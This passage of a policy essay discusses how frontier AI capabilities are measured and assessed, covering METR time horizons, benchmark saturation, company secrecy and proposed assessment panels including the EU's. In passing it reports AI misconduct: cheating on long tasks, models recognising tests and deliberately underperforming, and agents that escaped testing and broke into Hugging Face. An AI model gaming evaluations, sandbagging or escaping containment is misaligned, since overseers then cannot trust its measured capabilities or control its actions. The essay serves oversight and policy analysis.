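| Second half of 2026 | About 12 minutes | Real work inside OpenAI, calculated from Naam's ratios |
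| Second half of 2026 | About 9 minutes | Real work inside Google, calculated from Naam's ratios |

The last three rows come from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). METR's own series had largely ended by then. As of October 2026, Metavert listed no 80% horizon for any newer frontier model. Naam therefore compares time horizons that others converted from scores on an index of many benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI completes tasks for their own staff. The converted figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

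Part of that gap exists because the converted figure is for the best model available anywhere. When Naam uses each company's own model instead, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with AI. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible as described, no system could complete 80% of them. Naam acknowledges this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead. Even so, a ratio above 30 is too large to ignore. One could fairly say either that the half-hour finding is now far too low or that it was always too high for ordinary work.

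Comparing time horizons measured at different success rates can exaggerate progress. The February report gives a horizon of half an hour at 80% success, while the headline figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that same month, is 12 hours at a lower success rate. An official who compared the two figures would see a 24-fold increase. At 80% success the model's horizon is 70 minutes, a little over twice the report's figure.

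A 50% success rate can also be an average of tasks a system always completes and tasks it always fails, so it is easy to misread as the chance of success on any given task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the system for those.

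The UN panel's two benchmark scores, with data to May 2026, are the share of questions that the best system answered correctly, so they don't depend on a time horizon or a chosen success rate. However, they can go out of date quickly. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam had been rising by about 2.3 percentage points a month. If that continued, it would pass 60% by December, and an official still quoting the July report's 45% would be more than 15 points too low.

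FrontierMath has the opposite defect, because a score of 88% left only 12 points to gain, and even a perfect score at the end of the year would look like a small improvement. Yet mathematics was where AI advanced most visibly in those months. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. The February report had listed mathematics that needs new insight among the things AI could not do. FrontierMath could not have measured this change because its questions have known answers.

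Forecasts have held up as poorly as findings. One group of researchers tests how hard a problem AI models can solve without writing out their reasoning. The group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the 50% time horizon for such problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September the same group tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers could not be more precise because the model solved nearly everything in their tests.

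### What companies keep to themselves

Outsiders can correct an outdated finding about a public model by testing the next one, but they cannot test models that companies use only internally. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they have released.

The best view of such models so far comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the researchers learned of three unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. With these models included, Anthropic's scores on its index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

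The unreleased models changed the apparent trend in progress as well as its level. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. An expert panel using only public evidence could therefore have reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion.

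METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Readers cannot check this estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but ozone scientists had no such reason for secrecy, since publishing a measurement of chlorine did not help anyone make more of it.

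Some of the evidence that became public was weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because the employees had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. But the figure is memorable, and assessors who lack the better evidence may have little else to quote.

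These numbers bear on Anthropic's promise to take certain security and monitoring steps by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was a speedup of about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already reached that point. The range was wide enough for both the company and its critics to defend their positions, and the public could not see the material that might settle the disagreement.

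Outside testers who examine a model before release also depend on the developer's terms. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. A year earlier, METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Neither arrangement shows that a company softened a finding, but an assessment panel that cites the result cannot know what an earlier draft contained.

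### Tests that stop working

Access alone would not solve the problem, because the tests are becoming less useful. One cause is saturation, when models do so well on a test that their scores no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, so any further progress will barely show in the scores.

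Saturation also makes time horizons less precise. Testers need some tasks that a model can complete and some that it can't, to find the point between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to mark the upper limit of its abilities. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of the confidence interval was less than five times the bottom for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but more than eleven times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.6 three months later.

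Memorisation can also inflate test scores. If the answers to a test are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them and may do much worse on similar questions that were not in its training data. Testers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but other researchers then cannot look for faulty questions or judge whether the test measures what its makers think it does.

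Cheating also inflates some results. When METR's reviewers checked runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% illegitimate, according to Metavert. Finding such cases requires human review, which is one reason a time-horizon measurement usually takes METR at least one to two weeks.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes low scores less informative than high ones. A high score on a test of a dangerous capability still shows that the model has the capability, but a low score may only mean that the model recognised the test and performed below its ability, whether or not anyone instructed it to. Ozone assessors had to deal with faulty instruments and disputed records, but being measured did not change how the gases behaved.

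METR has responded to saturation by writing longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the first results, on tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

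These results are closer to real research, but they are harder to summarise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Both findings concern the same task, and a journalist could use the first to support a story about failure or the second to support one about rapid progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Computers can score thousands of tidy tasks, but experts have to judge messy ones, and they have time for only a few and may disagree.

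### The case that AI is well measured

There is a good argument that frontier AI is easier to assess than these comparisons suggest. Few technologies have had so many people measuring them so early. Testers can run the same model on the same task repeatedly, and METR normally does so six times per task, or about a thousand runs in all. Climate scientists cannot rerun the last century without its emissions, and nobody can test a mirror bacterium without first creating the danger. Ozone assessors had good instruments, but their forecasts still changed substantially and did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole.

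AI also has influential independent testers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 staff and that investors and AI companies follow its chart closely. Philanthropies provide most of its money, and the companies whose models it tests give it free computing credits but no cash. METR publishes its analysis code. It said Anthropic had shared much more in the autumn investigation than METR expected. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how AI performs on their own employees' work, the sort of evidence outsiders have long wanted.

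Critics reply that having many measurements doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The tasks have to be scored automatically, few involve limited resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and none requires working with other people's AI agents. Witkin also objects that the people whose times served as the human baseline were a small and unrepresentative group. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and that the chart covers software tasks, not intelligence in general.

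METR accepts much of this criticism. It compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project, and it has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a computer checks it. The critics' case is strongest against reading the chart as a forecast of when mass unemployment will arrive, and weaker against the claim that AI systems are improving quickly, since METR has found similar growth in other fields, though at different levels. AI is probably better measured than most technologies were at the same age, but the measurements are least reliable for the newest and most capable systems, which are the ones governments most need an assessment to cover.

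A second objection is that capability is a poor guide to harm, so it matters less if capability findings go out of date. The UN panel describes a chain from a technology to access, adoption, spread through the economy and, finally, effects on jobs and productivity. Each stage takes time and money. Companies have to retrain staff, reorganise their work and find profitable uses. When a time horizon doubles in four months, job losses do not double with it, and findings about employment may stay accurate for years.

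This argument is convincing for economic effects, and it is a reason for assessors to treat slow-moving and fast-moving subjects differently. It is much less convincing for misuse and loss of control. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's network needs access to the technology, but doesn't need the rest of the economy to have adopted it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during OpenAI's own training and testing, before any customer was involved. With dangers like these, the first harm may come very soon after a new capability appears, and it may come from a system that no outside assessor has seen.

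## What an assessment of frontier AI capabilities would need

If a new capability can do harm within weeks, through a system that no outsider has examined, governments need a different kind of assessment from the ones they get now. Researchers have proposed several designs since 2023, and parts of those designs already exist.

### Three proposals and their nearest equivalents

Ho and colleagues modelled their Commission on Frontier AI on the IPCC and the expert panels for biodiversity and ozone. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget and Dennis (2024) proposed dividing the work between a slower body and a faster one. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* summarises their plan. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposed giving the work to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference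 held every December.

| Proposal | What it would assess | Who would run it | Closest existing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities and how to manage them, who benefits from AI, and how regulation affects innovation | An intergovernmental commission, with mostly scientists in its working groups | The UN panel |
| Pouget and Dennis | Broad policy questions on a slow schedule, and extreme risks from powerful systems on a fast one | The UN for the slow part, and a separate organisation drawing on academics for the fast part | The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* |
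| Bommasani | Technical questions on which laws depend, such as which tests to trust | NeurIPS, through a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates | The EU's scientific panel, though it serves a regulator |

Ho and colleagues thought that the commission they had proposed, with its broad political representation, might fail to reach a scientific consensus, and that the pace of AI might call for smaller, less formal panels with less political authority.

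The division that Pouget and Dennis recommended now roughly exists, since the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope once the UN had its own panel. But the supposedly faster body appears to have published nothing since February 2026.

Bommasani distinguishes between summarising evidence, which he thinks the *International AI Safety Report* does well, and bringing experts to agreement, which he found no established body doing. He proposed some inexpensive trials, such as surveying researchers before and after a debate at NeurIPS. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, so a survey there could reach far more AI researchers than could sit on any panel. However, few attendees know much about viruses or bank security. The conference also depends heavily on industry money, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with that.

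Each proposal contains something useful for an assessment of frontier capabilities, but the assessment would also have to meet six requirements, all of which have drawbacks.

### A narrow question about capability

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the Bletchley report, said the reports should aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of the systems they cover. That suits a yearly survey of the field, but an official who has to decide something this month needs a narrower question answered, such as whether any AI system can take over a small company's network while people are defending it. Testers can answer that in a few weeks, and experts who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on the result.

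The question should also closely match the harm of concern, because a model that answers biology questions well may not help a novice make a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to take a drastic step, such as pausing development. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. A real trial would have to use harmless substitutes and would take much longer than a set of exam questions.

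Narrow questions leave out subjects that matter to some governments. A finding about network attacks is of little use to a government worried mainly about jobs or access to computing power, so the broad reports would still have to cover those subjects. Whoever chooses the questions also has considerable power, because nobody will look for a dangerous capability that the questions don't cover.

### Access to unreleased models

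An assessment limited to public models will miss the most capable ones. Assessors therefore need to test models that companies use only internally. They also need to choose the tests themselves. Companies will reasonably want to remove details that could help attackers or competitors. Assessors should then state in the published finding what kind of evidence the companies removed, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

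Government testing institutes are the obvious bodies to do this work, but they vary in resources and legal power. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that Britain's institute had about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. Institutes without regulatory powers need a company's consent to test its models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes secure testing infrastructure among its subjects, so part of the problem still needs research.

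Scientists without the same access to a model could not repeat the tests, and every additional person with access makes theft or a leak more likely. Companies may also become less forthcoming once they know that a bad result could lead to restrictions.

### Frequent updates with an expiry date

Every finding should carry a date after which officials should stop relying on it. If a capability doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow by a factor *k* is

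$$m = d \times \log_2 k$$

Suppose the assessors decide that a finding is out of date once the capability could have grown by 50% since the evidence cut-off. The finding would then last about four months if the capability doubles every seven months, and a little over two if it doubles every four. A finding about employment, which changes more slowly, might last a year or more. The assessors should also retire a finding early after some events, such as a developer reporting a model that does clearly better on the same test.

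A report by more than 100 experts can't come out every three months, so the frequent findings would have to be short, written by a small group and checked by fewer reviewers. More mistakes would get through. Officials might also assume that an expired finding had been disproved and drop the precautions based on it. To prevent this, governments could agree to keep measures based on a finding in force until a newer finding replaces it.

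### Probabilities and recorded dissent

Ressa's "minimum we all agree on" is a poor basis for decisions about rare disasters. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, as Bommasani notes, so the points they all accept include the least about those risks. Panel members could instead each estimate the probability of a precisely defined event. The report would publish the median and range, along with the reasons given by members whose estimates are far from the median.

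The median has the advantage that one member can't move it much by exaggerating. If one of 15 members raises an estimate from 60% to 99%, the mean rises by 2.6 percentage points, but the median stays the same if that member was already above it.

Short expiry dates would also let outsiders check the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. After a few dozen forecasts, readers would have some idea of how far to trust the panel. A climate panel can't build such a record for its projections to 2100.

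Published probabilities can look more exact than they are, and people can easily quote them without the reasons behind them. If a panel records dissent, anyone who dislikes a finding can cite the dissenting expert against it. The panel can reduce this problem by requiring dissenters to say what evidence would change their minds, but it can't stop a lobbyist from quoting only the dissent.

### Independence, with the United States, China and the companies taking part

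The people who vote on a finding should not work for a company or government with a stake in it. Yet the companies have the models, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. Ho and colleagues suggested a buffer between the experts and policymakers.

One workable compromise is to let companies supply data and comments, and let their scientists help with the testing, without giving them a vote. DuPont had trouble dismissing the 1988 ozone findings partly because one of its own scientists had sat on the panel. An AI company might find it similarly hard to dismiss findings if one of its scientists had watched the tests and could publish a written objection. The drawback is that the researchers who know an unreleased model best could not vote on what the evidence means.

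Scientists can take part in a personal capacity even if their governments refuse to, but that doesn't help if a government tells its companies not to cooperate. The absence of the United States would therefore be a serious weakness, though it may not be permanent. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, saw working with the new Congress as a chance to discuss global AI governance, though she expected it to take time.

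### Thresholds agreed in advance

The Montreal Protocol specifies when governments must consider new evidence. For AI, which changes within months, governments would also have to agree on which findings require a response.

Most proposals for international agreements use training compute as the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested limits ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Some proposals would revise the limit once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise it as often as every couple of months.

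A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but it depends on better tests. Righetti argued that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Evaluation awareness has weakened the first claim, since a model that can tell it is being tested may fail on purpose. The second claim still holds and is another reason to base thresholds on realistic trials instead of exam scores.

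Governments would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers must show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty limiting computing power, think developers should have to show that it is safe. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a release would go ahead under the first rule and wait under the second. Governments should make this political choice before they know which company's model it will affect. The scientists would then only have to report whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would keep their work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

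The main drawback of attaching automatic consequences to a finding is pressure on the scientists, because companies and governments then have strong reasons to dispute the test, the wording and the membership of the panel. Developers might also train models to score just below the threshold. The threshold itself may be in the wrong place, which would leave governments committed to reacting to the wrong thing.

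### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

European Union law already links experts' findings to official decisions. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 1 June, the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members and their nomination of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The members include two Americans, one Chinese researcher and Yoshua Bengio, who has a role in all three bodies.

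The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must first have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that the model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

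The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. A majority of the members, at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled, votes to issue the alert and gives reasons.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it.
3. The office either closes the alert or takes further steps, such as demanding documents, evaluating the model or requiring the developer to act. Before taking such steps, it must inform a board of member states' representatives.

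The AI Office must decide how to respond to an alert, but it doesn't have to act. It must give reasons for refusing the panel's request for information, but not for closing an alert. The rules set no numerical threshold for a dangerous capability, so the panel has to judge when a capability becomes a concrete risk.

The regulation bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The AI Office can refuse the request, and only that member and two colleagues may see the documents. If an alert were based on them, at least 28 of the 31 votes for it would have to come from members who had not read them.

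The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, covers the panel's work since October and doesn't mention any. But the regulation doesn't list alerts among the things the Commission must publish, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

The alert system also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained its full powers. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert in the first ten months.

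By the time of the panel's special meeting on 9 October, an alert would have added little. The AI Office had already sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The panel helped write further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests. The office sent these on 6 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A two-week deadline for handling alerts helps little if the experts don't hear about the danger.

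It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. Some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could enforce the Act against an unreleased model only after it had escaped, which an early warning should help to prevent.

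Even for released models, much of the evidence comes from the companies. In November a group of civil society organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results.

### A specimen finding

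The tests, systems and numbers in the following example are invented. The example follows on from the British tests of Claude Mythos, which used networks that nobody was defending.

| Element | Invented finding |
|---|---|
| Question | Can any AI system take over a small company's network, without human help, while people are defending it? |
| Date | Published 1 March 2027, with an evidence cut-off of 15 February 2027 |
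| Answer | Yes, in a simulation. The best system was an internal model, "System A". |
| Evidence | Two government institutes gave four systems 40 attempts each on a simulated network with three human defenders. They chose the tests. The developer removed the names of the software flaws from the published account. |
| Success rate | System A: 22 of 40, or 55% (95% confidence interval 40–69%). Best public system: 9 of 40. |
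| Confidence | High that System A can do this in the simulation. Medium that it could do the same to a real company. |
| Forecast | The panel's median probability that a public system will match System A by 15 May is 35% (range 10–70%). |
| Dissent | Three of the 15 members think the defenders were too inexperienced, and that System A would succeed less than 20% of the time against a well-run company. They would change their minds if it succeeded against professional defenders. |
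| Threshold | In October 2026 governments set the threshold at a success rate of 50%. System A has passed it, so they must announce a response within 14 days. |
| Expiry | 15 May 2027, or sooner if a developer reports a system that does clearly better |

The finding fits on a page, and an official could act on it without settling whether AI threatens humanity. It only partly covers severity, because it doesn't estimate how much damage such an attack would do. The forecast covers how near the danger is. The members don't say how the danger ranks against other problems, and the agreed response requires only that governments make a decision.

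System A's measured success rate is above the 50% threshold, but the confidence interval extends down to 40%, so the true rate could be below the threshold. Governments could instead require the whole interval to be above 50%, which would take at least 27 successes in 40 attempts. This stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but more late alarms, which is an instance of the evidence dilemma. Governments would have to choose between the two rules when they set the threshold.

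### Whether experts disagree too much

Some AI researchers expect machines to replace all human labour within a few years, while others expect AI to be much like earlier technologies. People who disagree this much may not be able to write a useful joint finding.

Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before long effort brought them to consensus. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because an AI panel would have months instead of decades. His stronger argument is that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement that the risks of making AI more open should be judged by how much they add to existing dangers, though experts disagreed on the amount.

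Researchers also agree only partly on methods, and they are still divided over compute thresholds. In the specimen, the members agree on what happened in 40 attempts but not on what the results mean for a real company. The panel can still publish the finding because it includes both views.

The objection still holds for questions such as the probability of human extinction. A panel could collect estimates, but testing could not show which were right before the finding expired. An assessment of capabilities should leave such questions to others.

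### Whether speed destroys legitimacy

A small group that publishes every few months can't consult 190 governments. Scientists in poorer countries would have the least time to comment, which is one reason India and others have resisted a faster IPCC timetable. A rushed panel also makes avoidable mistakes that opponents will use against it.

Most of what makes an assessment fair can be settled before the assessment itself begins. Governments could take a year to agree on the questions, the rules for choosing panel members, the thresholds and the burden of proof. A small panel would then apply these rules quickly, and governments would review the rules every year. The UN could run the first stage, which would be close to what Pouget and Dennis recommended. The EU has done something similar on a smaller scale. It took almost a year to recruit its panel after calling for applicants, but its officials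 should now need only two weeks to process a complete alert.

Under this arrangement, a government may still accept a threshold in principle and then reject it when its own leading company crosses it. No procedure can prevent that, but the government would at least have to explain why it no longer accepted a rule it had helped to write. An assessment also loses legitimacy if it takes so long that the system it describes has been replaced by the time anyone reads it.
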